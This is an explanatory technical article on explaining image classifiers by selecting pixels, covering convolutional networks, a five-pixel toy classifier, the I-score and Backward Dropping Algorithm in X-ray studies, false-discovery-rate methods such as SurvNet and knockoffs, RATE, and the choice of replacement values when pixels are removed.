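# Explaining an image classifier by selecting pixels: what the selection does and does not explain

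## Convolutional networks, pixels and the questions an explanation can answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". A pixel selection is a subset of the picture's pixels offered as the reason for that class. Much of the work on pixel selection concerns convolutional neural networks, which by 2013 were "the architecture of choice for large-scale image recognition", according to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Such a network can contain more than a hundred million numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than the developers, sets their values. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) traces the demand for explanations to the fact that the people who built a system often cannot say how it reaches its output.

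### From pixel values to class scores

The network receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 locations and 150,528 numbers.

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, 3 by 3 in most VGG layers. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the whole picture. For example, a filter might have the weights −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows. In a grey picture where 0 is black and 1 is white, this filter gives 3 on a patch whose left column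 is black and right column is white, and 0 on a patch of uniform brightness. It therefore measures how strongly a dark-to-light edge is present at each place, and the grid of results is called a feature map. The network then replaces negative results with 0, a step called rectification. A light-to-dark edge, which scores −3, becomes 0 on this map, so a different filter has to detect it.

The 64 filters in VGG's first layer produce 64 feature maps. Later layers apply their filters to the maps of the layer before, so they can combine edges into corners, textures or parts of objects. They also cover more of the picture. Simonyan and Zisserman note that two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters span 5 by 5 pixels, and three span 7 by 7. At five points the network shrinks its maps by max-pooling, which divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest value in each. The side of the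 map falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, while the number of maps grows to 512. A pooled map still shows that an edge was present in a block, but not which of the four positions it was in.

Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every value in the layer before, turn the last maps into 1,000 class scores, one for each class. Finally, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

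Explaining a class's score can give a different answer from explaining its probability. Suppose there are only two classes, with a score of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat". The probability of "dog" is then 0.88. If blacking out some pixels lowers the "cat" score to 1 but leaves the "dog" score at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores for this reason.

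### Why a pixel has no fixed meaning

Zednik's running example is a program that assesses loan applications. Its inputs include income and date of birth, which mean the same thing for every applicant. The pixel in row 100, column 80 has no fixed meaning, because it can fall on a dog's eye in one photograph and on grass in the next. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat this as a key difficulty for the field, since pixel values do not correspond to the concepts people think in.

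Convolution makes location matter even less. The filter weights are the same everywhere, so a whisker in the top left corner produces the same response as one in the bottom right. Simonyan and Zisserman also deliberately varied the location during training. At each step they rescaled a photograph, cut a random 224 by 224 pixel piece from it and flipped some of the pieces left to right. In one version they rescaled the shorter side to anywhere from 256 to 512 pixels, so a single photograph supplied the same whisker at many places and sizes.

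Location still has some influence. VGG's first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the final 7 by 7 maps, so the network could learn that sky tends to be at the top. But a pixel's contribution depends mostly on its neighbours. A white pixel can belong to a whisker, a printed letter or a speck of noise, and its value alone is not enough to tell which.

### What an explanation method returns

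An explanation method outputs a selection, a ranking or an attribution. A selection is a subset of pixel locations without weights. A ranking orders the locations by importance, and keeping only the top-ranked ones gives a selection of any desired size. An attribution gives every pixel a number for its share in, or effect on, the network's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the decomposition of a single prediction into one contribution per feature. A saliency map shows these numbers as an image, with bright spots for important pixels.

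Sorting an attribution gives a ranking, and cutting the ranking gives a selection, but neither step can be reversed. A selection of 100 pixels does not show whether ten of them had nearly all the influence on the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) therefore describes selection as a coarse attribution, with a yes or no in place of a number. Selection has one advantage, which is that it can judge pixels as a group. Many methods search directly for a good set instead of cutting a ranking, for example the *k* pixels that give the highest output when only those *k* remain. The best set of ten may not contain the best set of five, in which case no single ranking can produce both sets.

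Explanations can also be local, covering one image, or global, covering a whole class or dataset. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives an example using CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder. This network processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters over it. The concept "fishing" may be unimportant for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but important for one photograph of a dog in water.

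Local explanations made of pixels are hard to turn into global ones. A saliency map covers one picture, as Kim and colleagues point out, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" has to go through the pictures one at a time. One can average the maps instead, and *¶ILCRO* (2020) considers how an importance map behaves on average over a dataset. The average describes locations, however, and cats appear in different places in ordinary photographs, so it will mix one cat's ears with the sofa behind another.

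### Four meanings of "why this label?"

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, hold that an explanation needs a stated target, some particular aspect of the system that the reader is supposed to understand better afterwards. "Why this label?" does not state one. It can mean at least four things:

- What in the data predicts the label?
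- What does this network respond to in general?
- What fixed the network's output on this image?
- What internal computation produced that output?

Zednik retells a well-known, probably apocryphal story about engineers who trained a network to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned to classify the weather. A study of the photographs alone would show that both the tank's shape and the sky predict the label. Both therefore have data-level importance, meaning that they carry information about the true label regardless of how any network uses it. Only the sky had model-level importance, meaning that it affected this network's output, and finding that out required experiments on the network.

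Many such experiments remove pixels and compare the network's output with a reference, and the choice of reference determines which question the result answers. Covert and colleagues found that some methods rate a set of pixels S by −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where F(x_S) is the network's output when only those pixels are available, y is the true label and ℓ measures error. Others use −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)), where F(x) is the output on the full image. The two ratings tend to agree when the network is right. But if it mistakes a wolf for a husky, the pixels that pushed it towards "husky" rate highly against its own output and poorly against the true label.

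The features a network responds to in general can also differ from those that decided a single case. Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and found that stripes matter for the class "zebra". Across many zebra pictures, they measured the fraction whose "zebra" score would rise if the network's internal values moved slightly in the direction associated with stripes. In a single picture where a bush hides half the zebra, the network may still have chosen the label because of the ears.

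Zednik argues that identifying important pixels is not enough to explain a network's internal computation. He adapts David Marr's levels of explanation from cognitive science to distinguish what a system does, why it does it, and how. Maps of important pixels describe what the system does, and they also show why if the bright pixels look like something recognisable. Explaining how requires describing the steps between input and output. One way to do this is to find feature detectors, which are internal units that react reliably to a feature, are the only units to do so, and influence the output. Zednik's example is a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units associated with trees, and when they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures.

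### The five-pixel example

A classifier with five pixels is small enough to check by hand. Each pixel, x1 to x5, is either 0 or 1, and the score is

f = x1 + x2 − x1x2 + x3x4

The decision is "object" when f reaches 2. The first part, x1 + x2 − x1x2, equals 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, so these two pixels are interchangeable. The second part, x3x4, equals 1 only if both pixels are 1, so neither x3 nor x4 contributes without the other. The formula does not contain x5. Of the 32 possible pictures, six count as "object".

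When all five pixels in the picture are 1, f = 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2. The obvious way to measure a pixel's contribution is to set that pixel to 0, leave the others alone and record how far f falls. The 0 is the baseline, the value that replaces a removed pixel. In the notation of Covert and colleagues, the importance of pixel *i* is u(D) − u(D∖{i}), the output with the full set of pixels D minus the output with every pixel except *i*.

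| Pixels set to 0 | f | Drop in f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | – | object |
| x1 | 2 | 0 | object |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | object |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | no object |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | no object |
| x5 | 2 | 0 | object |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | no object |
| x3 and x4 | 1 | 1 | no object |

The drops for single pixels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. By this measure x1 and x2 are as irrelevant as x5, because removing either one has no effect while the other remains. Yet removing both changes the decision, and removing x5 never does. The mistake doesn't show in the total either. The five drops add up to 2, exactly the value of f, because x3 and x4 each get full credit for a point that requires both. Since x1, x2 and x5 tie for third place, someone who selects the top three pixels could end up with x3, x4 and x5. With only those three at 1, f is 1 and the classifier no longer detects the object.

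Starting with every pixel at 0 and switching on each pixel alone produces the opposite mistake. The value of f rises by 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so x3 and x4 now look useless. Covert and colleagues explain that, in general, both procedures miss interactions between pixels because they make only one comparison per pixel.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already illustrated this problem in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, which would suggest that neither value matters. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) drew a small neural network with the same behaviour and noted that its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is also zero when both inputs are 1.

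*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) includes a test in which the image contains two patches, either of which is enough to produce the full output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one patch. Most of the other methods highlighted both, though some may have done so only because they highlight nearly everything.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to consider every subset of the inputs, which is the idea behind Shapley values. Five pixels have 32 subsets. For a VGG picture of 50,176 pixels, the number of subsets has about 15,000 digits, so in practice one can only sample them. Removing pixels one at a time takes one run of the network per pixel, and people still do it. Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag used this method in *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) on a fully connected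 network, not a convolutional one, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They set each of the 784 pixels to zero in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class. For an ankle boot that the network classified correctly, with a probability of 99.6%, the influential pixels lay mostly around the toe and heel. For a pair of trousers that it mistook for a bag, with a probability of 48.6%, they were spread over the outline and the interior. The paper presents these maps as qualitative insight into single predictions, not as evidence about the model as a whole. The toy example suggests that a dark area on such a map may be irrelevant, or may contain pixels that can substitute for one another.

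The four questions have different answers even for this formula. On the picture with all pixels at 1, switching a single pixel to 0 lowers f only if that pixel is x3 or x4. Over all 32 pictures, switching x1 changes f whenever x2 is 0, and switching x3 changes f whenever x4 is 1. Each happens half the time, and the same is true for x2 and x4, so the first four pixels have equal influence overall. The formula doesn't determine which pixels predict the label in the data. If x5 were 1 in every training picture of an object and 0 in all the others, it would predict the label perfectly, but f would still not depend on it.

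The formula also does not determine how a network computes f internally. One network could compute the first part as x1 + max(0, x2 − x1) and another as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). The first network's hidden unit is active only when x2 is 1 and x1 is 0, while the second network's is active only when both are 0. The outputs agree on all 32 pictures, so no experiment that changes pixels and records f can distinguish the two networks.

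## Choosing pixels by how well they predict the label

"What in the data predicts the label?" is the only one of the four questions that can be answered without a network, using only a collection of images with their true labels. A pixel may predict the label by itself or only in combination with other pixels. Statisticians use the term "variable selection" for the search for inputs that predict an outcome.

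### The influence score

Lo and Yin (2021), in *A Novel Interaction-based Methodology Towards Explainable AI*, rate sets of inputs with the influence score, or I-score. The score works on inputs with few possible values, so each pixel first becomes either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright). A set of m pixels then divides the images into 2^m cells, and all the images in one cell have the same values at those m pixels. Two pixels, for example, give the four cells 00, 01, 10 and 11. The score is

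I = (1/(n s²)) Σ n_j² (Ȳ_j − Ȳ)²

where n is the number of images, n_j the number in cell j, Ȳ_j the mean label in that cell, Ȳ the mean label of all images and s² the variance of the labels. If the labels are 0 and 1, a mean label is just the share of images in class 1. The score is high when these shares differ a lot from cell to cell.

The formula is simpler when half the images belong to each class. For each cell, we square the difference between the numbers of images in the two classes. We then add up the squares and divide by n.

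Suppose the label is Y = X1 + X2 mod 2, which is 1 if exactly one of the two pixels is 1. A third pixel, X3, is unrelated to the label. There are 80 images, ten for each combination of X1, X2 and X3. The set {X1, X2} divides the images into four cells of 20, each containing only one class, so its score is 4 × 20² / 80 = 20. X1 alone gives two cells of 40, each with 20 images from each class, so its score is 0. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so Lo and Yin score sets of inputs as well as single inputs.

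Adding X3 produces eight cells of ten images, and the I-score falls to 8 × 10² / 80 = 10. It falls because n_j is squared, which penalises a set that splits the images into more cells than necessary. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association, multiplies by n_j instead of n_j² and gives 80 for both {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X3}.

Adding more irrelevant pixels also cannot produce a high score. If the cells are equally large, one irrelevant pixel scores 0.5 on average, three together score 0.875, and the average stays below 1 for any number of them. The average of the chi-squared statistic, by contrast, keeps growing with the number of cells.

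However, the penalty makes the I-score favor smaller sets of pixels, so a higher score does not always mean better predictions. On the same 80 images, a single pixel that matched the label 90% of the time would score 25.6, more than the pair X1 and X2, which predicts the label perfectly.

### Searching for a good set

There are far too many sets of pixels to score them all. Lo and Yin use the Backward Dropping Algorithm, which works as follows:

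1. Draw a starting set of k inputs at random and compute its score.
2. Remove each input in turn, compute the score of the rest, and put the input back.
3. Discard for good the input whose removal left the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one input is left.
5. Return the set that had the highest score at any point.

The whole procedure then starts again from other random sets. In the example with 80 images, it begins with {X1, X2, X3} and a score of 10:

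| Current set | Score without X1 | Score without X2 | Score without X3 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X1, X2, X3} | 0 | 0 | 20 | X3 |
| {X1, X2} | 0 | 0 | – | X1 or X2 |

The highest score during the search was 20, so the algorithm returns {X1, X2}. A search in the opposite direction, which adds pixels one at a time, could not have used the scores to choose its first pixel, because all three pixels score 0 alone.

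The algorithm can only find X1 and X2 if both are in the starting set. For a VGG picture with 50,176 locations, the chance that a random set of ten contains two particular pixels is about 1 in 28 million. Much larger starting sets don't help, because sixteen pixels already give 65,536 cells. If nearly every image is alone in its cell, the score is close to 1 whatever the labels are, and chance decides which pixels the algorithm discards first. Of Lo and Yin's two applications to X-rays, one avoids this by scoring the few hundred feature maps of a trained network, and the other by searching for pixels inside very small windows.

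### Pneumonia: selecting feature maps

In the pneumonia study, Lo and Yin used a collection of children's chest X-rays, 1,341 normal and 3,875 with pneumonia. They set aside 300 of each for testing and drew 3,000 of each, with repeats, for training and validation. They fed the X-rays into VGG16, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and computed I-scores for the 512 feature maps of its last convolutional layer. A small single-layer network then classified the X-rays from the maps.

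They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher output than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% corresponds to guessing.

| Input to the small network | Its parameters | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 maps from VGG16 | over 131,000 | 98.7% |
| About 70 selected maps | about 8,000 | 98.3% |
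| About 200 selected maps | about 10,000 | 99.3% |
| The 512 maps without those 200 | – | 57.4% |
| All 5,216 maps from seven networks | over 1.31 million | 99.7% |
| About 400 selected maps | about 20,000 | 99.7% |
| The 5,216 maps without those 400 | – | 54.2% |

The selection keeps what the small network needs. But the reduction from 1.31 million parameters to 20,000, which Lo and Yin report as 98%, applies only to that network. Every X-ray must still pass through the large networks that produce the maps, and VGG16 alone has about 138 million parameters.

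The drop to 57.4% is harder to interpret. If Lo and Yin trained a new classifier on the remaining 312 maps, the drop shows that those maps contain little information about pneumonia. If they kept the old classifier and blanked out its most important inputs, the drop shows only that this classifier depended on those inputs.

Selecting maps also differs from selecting pixels, because each value in VGG16's last convolutional layer depends on a square of up to 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the picture. To show locations, Lo and Yin drew class activation maps, which are heat maps built from the last feature maps, for ten X-rays with pneumonia. They were concerned that a network might base its decision on the liver or stomach instead of the lungs, and they report that the 19 highest-scoring maps point to the site of the disease. But keeping only 19 of the 512 maps produces a different classifier,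 so its heat map does not explain how the classifier with 512 maps made its decisions.

The thresholds for these pictures are also wrong as printed. The paper gives 53 maps with a score above 200, 39 above 150 and 19 above 100, but every map above 200 is also above 100, so the counts should rise as the threshold falls. They would make sense in reverse order, with 19 maps above 200 and 53 above 100.

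### COVID-19: selecting pixels in small windows

Lo and Yin (2021), in *An Interaction-based Convolutional Neural Network (ICNN)*, applied the score to pixels directly. Their network takes X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels and moves a window of 2 by 2 pixels across them in steps of two. It skips the first few rows and columns because the margins of the X-rays are dark. In each window, the Backward Dropping Algorithm chooses whichever subset of the four pixels has the highest I-score.

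The network then replaces the window with a single number, the mean label of the image's cell. Suppose the algorithm keeps the two upper pixels of a window, and 70% of the training images in which both are bright show COVID-19. Any new image in which both are bright gets the value 0.7 for that window. The result is a 61 by 61 grid of numbers, and a picture of this grid shows where an X-ray resembles those of COVID-19 patients.

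Each window has its own selected pixels and its own table of mean labels, unlike in ordinary convolution, so the method depends on the images being roughly aligned. Rough alignment is a reasonable assumption for chest X-rays but not for photographs of dogs.

Lo and Yin first tested the idea on artificial images of 6 by 6 pixels. The label equalled X1 + X2 mod 2 half the time and X3 + X4 + X5 mod 2 the other half, so knowing either group allows 75% correct predictions. In the window containing X1 and X2, the score rose from 160 to 320 and then to 638 as the algorithm discarded the two irrelevant pixels. This doubling follows from the formula, but scores this large would require about 10,000 images, which is the size of the test set, and the training set had 500. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, had an AUC of 50%, while a classifier built on the selected sets reached about 75%. The window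 size mattered because X3, X4 and X5 lie side by side in a row, and only a 3 by 3 window could contain all three.

The real dataset had 576 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 2,000 from healthy people. Lo and Yin kept 60 of each for testing and enlarged the rest to 5,000 per class by adding copies with random noise. The simplest version of the network, with 7,442 parameters, had a test AUC of 98.5%. Adding a hidden layer of 64 units raised this to 99.7%, and the best version reached 99.8%. Lo and Yin compare this with 99.0% for ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and 99.2% for the smaller SqueezeNet in earlier work on the same collection.

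These differences are too small to rank the methods. With 60 images in each class, the AUC is calculated from 3,600 pairs. If one COVID-19 image had a lower output than all 60 healthy ones, 60 pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUC would fall by 1.7 percentage points, more than the whole gap between 98.5% and 99.8%. The results do show that a network with very few parameters can separate these two groups of images using tables of mean labels.

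### Does an explanation have to avoid fitted models?

Lo and Yin present the I-score as more than a useful way to reduce the number of inputs. In the pneumonia study they set three conditions for any method of selecting inputs that deserves to be called explainable:

- It must not depend on a fitted model.
- It must give a number for the influence of a set of inputs, and this number should rise when an influential input joins the set and fall when noise does.
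- The number must relate to predictivity, the highest rate of correct predictions that the set allows.

They then define the explainability of a set of inputs as its score under a method that meets these conditions. Class activation maps fail by this standard because they require access to a trained network. The argument for the first condition has the following steps:

1. An explanation should show how the inputs X influence the outcome Y.
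2. Anyone who fits a model f and explains Y through f(X) has to understand the internal structure of f.
3. Nobody can write out a network with hundreds of millions of parameters in an understandable form.
4. Any mistakes in f carry over into the explanation.
5. The explanation should therefore come directly from X and Y.

Most of the disagreement is over step 1. Y is the true label, for instance whether a child has pneumonia. If a doctor wants to know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, step 4 is a good reason to leave the network out, because the network's mistakes would distort the answer. But a doctor who wants to know why the network labelled a healthy child as ill is asking about f(X), so the explanation has to account for the network's mistake.

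Step 2 is also too strong, because one can set a pixel to 0 and record the change in f without knowing anything about f's internal structure. The pneumonia study only partly meets the first condition, because although it scores the 512 feature maps without using a fitted network, the maps themselves come from one.

The five-pixel example shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. Suppose the classifier f correctly labels 80 images, 40 with an object and 40 without. As before, x5 equals the label in every image. Suppose also that f is 1 for every image without an object, and that x3 is 1 in half of those images. In the images with an object, x3 must be 1, because f cannot reach 2 otherwise.

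The pixel x5 scores 2 × 40² / 80 = 40, the highest any set can reach on these images, while x3 scores only 2 × 20² / 80 = 10. If the Backward Dropping Algorithm starts with {x3, x5}, which scores 30, it discards x3 and returns x5. But f does not contain x5, and f cannot detect an object without x3.

A score computed only from pixels and labels cannot show which pixels a particular network responds to, whatever its formula. The score is the same for every network, but two networks trained on the same images can respond to different pixels. The selection is more informative about the COVID-19 network because it is part of that network. A pixel that the algorithm discards cannot affect the output, but a pixel that it keeps may still have little effect, since the output layer can give that pixel's window a weight close to zero.

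A data-level score is still useful for checking a dataset before training a network on it. The engineers in the tank story could have used one to notice that the sky predicted the label. A feature that predicts the label in one collection of images but has no lasting connection to it is called a shortcut. A high score for x5 means that a network could learn to rely on it, and experiments on the trained network can then show whether it did.

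Medical images need this kind of check. If the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from different hospitals or machines than those of healthy people, lettering, borders or contrast could also predict the label. Lo and Yin point out that the lungs look cloudy in the COVID-19 images and dark in the healthy ones, which is a plausible medical reason for high scores there. But their test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut present throughout the collection would have raised the test AUC too. The comparison with healthy people also can't show whether the selected pixels are specific to COVID-19, because other lung infections can make the lungs look cloudy.

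### How many of the selected pixels are there by chance?

The I-score ranks sets, but it does not tell the user how many of the selected pixels are false positives. Statisticians often measure this with the false discovery rate,

FDR = E[V / (V + S)]

where V is the number of irrelevant inputs in the selection, S is the number of relevant ones, and E denotes the average over repetitions of the whole procedure. If a selection contains 20 pixels and two of them are irrelevant, the proportion of false discoveries is 0.1.

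*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) introduces SurvNet, a method that estimates the false discovery rate by adding inputs that are certain to be irrelevant. For a picture of 784 pixels, SurvNet creates 784 surrogate inputs by shuffling the pixel values of the whole dataset. It then trains a network on all 1,568 inputs and measures each one's importance by the squared derivative of the network's error with respect to that input, averaged over the training images. SurvNet removes the least important inputs, continues training with the rest, and repeats the cycle.

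If 11 surrogates are left, roughly 11 irrelevant pixels have probably survived too. With 114 real pixels left, the estimated false discovery rate is 11/114, or about 0.096. SurvNet stops when the estimate falls to the target, for example 0.1. The estimate is 1 at the start, when all the pixels and surrogates are present. With the fastest setting, SurvNet removes 706 inputs in the first step and fewer per step as it approaches the target.

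Song and Li tested SurvNet on simulated data in which they knew which inputs were relevant. In one test they took real pictures of the digit 0, assigned them to two classes at random and changed the average brightness of 64 pixels in one class. SurvNet found 59 of the 64 on average, with an actual false discovery rate of 0.107. In a harder test, the 64 relevant inputs had the same average in both classes but varied more in one of them. SurvNet found only 23, but that was enough to reduce the classification error from 49.4% to 0.5%. It had removed many relevant inputs early on because the initial network did little better than chance, which made its derivatives a poor guide to relevance.

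SurvNet was also applied to the digits 4 and 9 in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, using a fully connected network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. It selected about 114 of the 784 pixels, mainly in four regions where the digits differ. These include the top, which is open in many 4s and closed in a 9, and the bottom, where some 9s have a hook. Nobody knows which pixels are truly relevant here, so the false discovery rate cannot be checked.

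When Song and Li repeated the selection 25 times, two runs shared about 77% of their selected pixels. Using the same surrogates in every run raised this only to 79%, so most of the variation came from training the network. The relation between pixels and labels in the data was the same in every run. SurvNet is meant to find inputs that predict the outcome, but its selection also depends partly on how the network it uses turned out in training.

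Song and Li also state that selecting pixels for a whole dataset is of little use when objects can appear anywhere in the image, as in ImageNet photographs. MNIST digits, by contrast, are centred. The same limit applies to the I-score.

### Why neighbouring pixels hide each other

Real pixels are usually correlated with their neighbours, but shuffling removes these correlations from the surrogates. An irrelevant pixel next to a relevant one may therefore look more important than any surrogate. Knockoffs are artificial inputs that avoid this problem by imitating the correlations among the real ones.

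*DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) gives the two requirements for knockoffs. Swapping any group of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged. Given the real inputs, the knockoffs must also carry no further information about the outcome. An irrelevant input is then equally likely to look more or less important than its knockoff.

This symmetry allows an estimate of the number of false discoveries. Let W_j be the importance of input j minus that of its knockoff. The method selects every input whose W_j is at least t. Suppose this gives 40 inputs, while four others have a W_j of −t or lower. An irrelevant input is as likely to have a W_j of at least t as one of −t or lower, so about four of the 40 are probably irrelevant, and the estimated false discovery rate is 0.1. The method uses the smallest t for which this estimate meets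 the target.

A useful selection method must find relevant inputs as well as control its error rate. Lu and colleagues first fed the inputs and their knockoffs into an ordinary fully connected network. In a nonlinear simulation with 200 inputs, ten of them relevant, this network found none. DeepPINK adds a layer that connects each input only with its own knockoff, so training has to divide the weight between the two. DeepPINK found all ten, with a false discovery rate of 0.04 against a target of 0.2. Lu and colleagues applied it to data on HIV mutations and gut bacteria, not to images, and left a convolutional version for later work.

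Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead train a network under increasingly strong penalties on its weights and record the strongest penalty at which each weight is still nonzero. They count an input as important if its weights stay nonzero under strong penalties. One version uses only the first layer, and another uses all layers. A further version retrains the network several times and keeps the inputs that are selected often.

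In a simulation with 100 inputs, 33 of them relevant, the version with all layers had a false discovery rate of 0.22, against a target of 0.1, and found only 11% of the relevant inputs. Combining ten runs of the first-layer version found 61% with no false discoveries. Liao and colleagues caution that the false discovery rate can exceed its target when the inputs are skewed. Pixel values in images like those in MNIST are skewed, because most pixels are black in most pictures. The simulated inputs were also independent, whereas the pixels in an image are correlated.

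Dependence between pixels causes a more basic problem than a missed target, because it can make a test miss pixels that predict the label. Lu and colleagues count an input as relevant only if it adds information about the outcome when all the other inputs are known. If the next pixel, x6, is a copy of x5, neither adds information once the other is known. A test of each pixel given all the others will therefore find neither, although each one alone predicts the label perfectly. The single-pixel test of f likewise missed both x1 and x2.

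In the knockoff construction that Liao and colleagues describe, a standardised pixel and its knockoff have a correlation of 1 − s, where s is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of the pixels' correlation matrix. For two pixels with a correlation of 0.5, s is 1, and each knockoff is uncorrelated with its original. For two neighbours with a correlation of 0.99, s is only 0.02, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.98 with its original. A pixel and its knockoff are then so similar that their importance can hardly differ. Since the construction uses the same s for every pixel, one pair of nearly identical neighbours weakens the test for the whole picture.

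The I-score handles copies differently. The set {x5, x6} scores 40, the same as either pixel alone, so the Backward Dropping Algorithm arbitrarily discards one. The selection still contains the information, but if it includes x5 and not x6, that does not mean x6 is less informative. When pixels are strongly correlated, it makes more sense to ask about a patch than about a single location.

### Ranking pixels for a fitted network

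Some methods use a trained network without altering any images, by examining how the network's output varies over a dataset. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) develops one such method from an existing measure called RATE, short for "relative centrality". The method ranks all pixels by their importance for a given network across many images.

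RATE requires a network that quantifies the uncertainty in its outputs. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues used one whose final layer has probability distributions in place of fixed weights. They define a pixel's effect size as the covariance between its brightness and the network's output before conversion to a probability. Because the weights are uncertain, the effect sizes have a joint probability distribution. For each pixel, RATE measures how much knowing that its effect size is zero would change the distribution of all the other effect sizes. It then scales the results to add up to 1.

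Here each effect size is a covariance involving only one pixel, so neighbouring pixels that are nearly identical get nearly identical effect sizes. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues chose the covariance for this reason, after finding that a calculation using all pixels jointly became unstable when the pixels were highly correlated. They also extended RATE to groups of inputs, but tested that version on genes, not image patches.

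They tried RATE on a network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, using MNIST images cropped to 324 pixels. To test a ranking, they shuffled the values of the top-ranked pixels between test images and measured how fast the accuracy fell. For comparison, they averaged the magnitudes of the values in several gradient-based saliency maps over many images. They also trained two decision-tree methods, random forests and gradient boosting machines, to imitate the network and ranked the pixels by their importance to these models.

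For zeros versus ones, the averaged saliency maps caused the fastest fall in accuracy, ahead of RATE. For even versus odd digits, RATE was among the best, along with the plain averaged gradient and the gradient boosting machine. All the rankings did better than shuffling pixels at random. RATE therefore found pixels that mattered to the network but had no consistent advantage over a simple average of gradients.

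RATE's computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of pixels, which limits its use on larger images. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues found it hard to go beyond about 10,000 inputs, a fifth of the locations in a VGG picture. RATE also requires each input to have the same meaning in every example. The researchers suggest that aligned medical images would meet this condition, but high-quality ones can have around a million pixels.

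RATE is based on the network's output rather than the true label, so if the network makes systematic mistakes, the ranking can reflect them. But the ranking still does not show which pixels the network uses. In the 80 images described earlier, the covariance with f is 0.25 for x5 and 0.125 for x3. x5 has twice the effect size of x3, even though f depends on x3 and does not contain x5, because x5 happens to vary with the output.

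*Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) presents another way to measure the global effect of each input on a fixed model. The method reweights the test examples to raise or lower the average of one input, while keeping the weighted dataset as close as possible to the original, and measures how the predictions and the error rate change. To raise the average of x5 from 0.5 to 0.8, each image with x5 = 1 gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the others a weight of 0.4. This also raises the share of images that f classifies as "object" from 50% to 80%, although x5 has no effect on f.

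Bachoc and colleagues avoid altering the examples because changing one input while leaving the rest alone ignores the correlations between them and can produce examples unlike any in the training or test data. But in these 80 images x5 always equals the label, so no weighting of the images can separate its effect from that of the pixels that f does use. Separating them requires an image in which only x5 has changed.

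## What it means to remove a pixel

Changing only x5 in an image is easy because x5 is either 0 or 1, but a pixel in a photograph can have nearly 17 million colours. One also can't leave a pixel empty, because a convolutional network's filters multiply the values beneath them and so need a number at every location. To find out what the network would do "without" a pixel, one has to choose a replacement value.

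### Possible replacements

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared several replacements, and Covert and colleagues list others. The main ones are:

- **Fixed colour.** Every removed pixel gets the same value, such as black.
- **Dataset mean.** Every removed pixel gets the average red, green and blue of the training images, which is a shade of grey for ImageNet.
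- **Blur.** Every removed pixel gets a weighted average of the original pixels around it. Chang and colleagues used bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 10 pixels.
- **Noise.** Every removed pixel gets randomly drawn colour values.
- **Values from other images.** The removed pixels get the values found at the same locations in another picture from the dataset.
- **In-fill.** A generative model, which is a network trained to complete pictures, produces new content that fits the pixels that remain.

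The choice of baseline can determine which pixels seem relevant. In the five-pixel picture with every pixel at 1, a baseline of 0 gave drops in f of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. With a baseline of 1, each "removed" pixel keeps its value, so all five drops are 0, and replacing the whole picture leaves f at 2. Every pixel then seems irrelevant, including x3 and x4, although f cannot detect an object without them.

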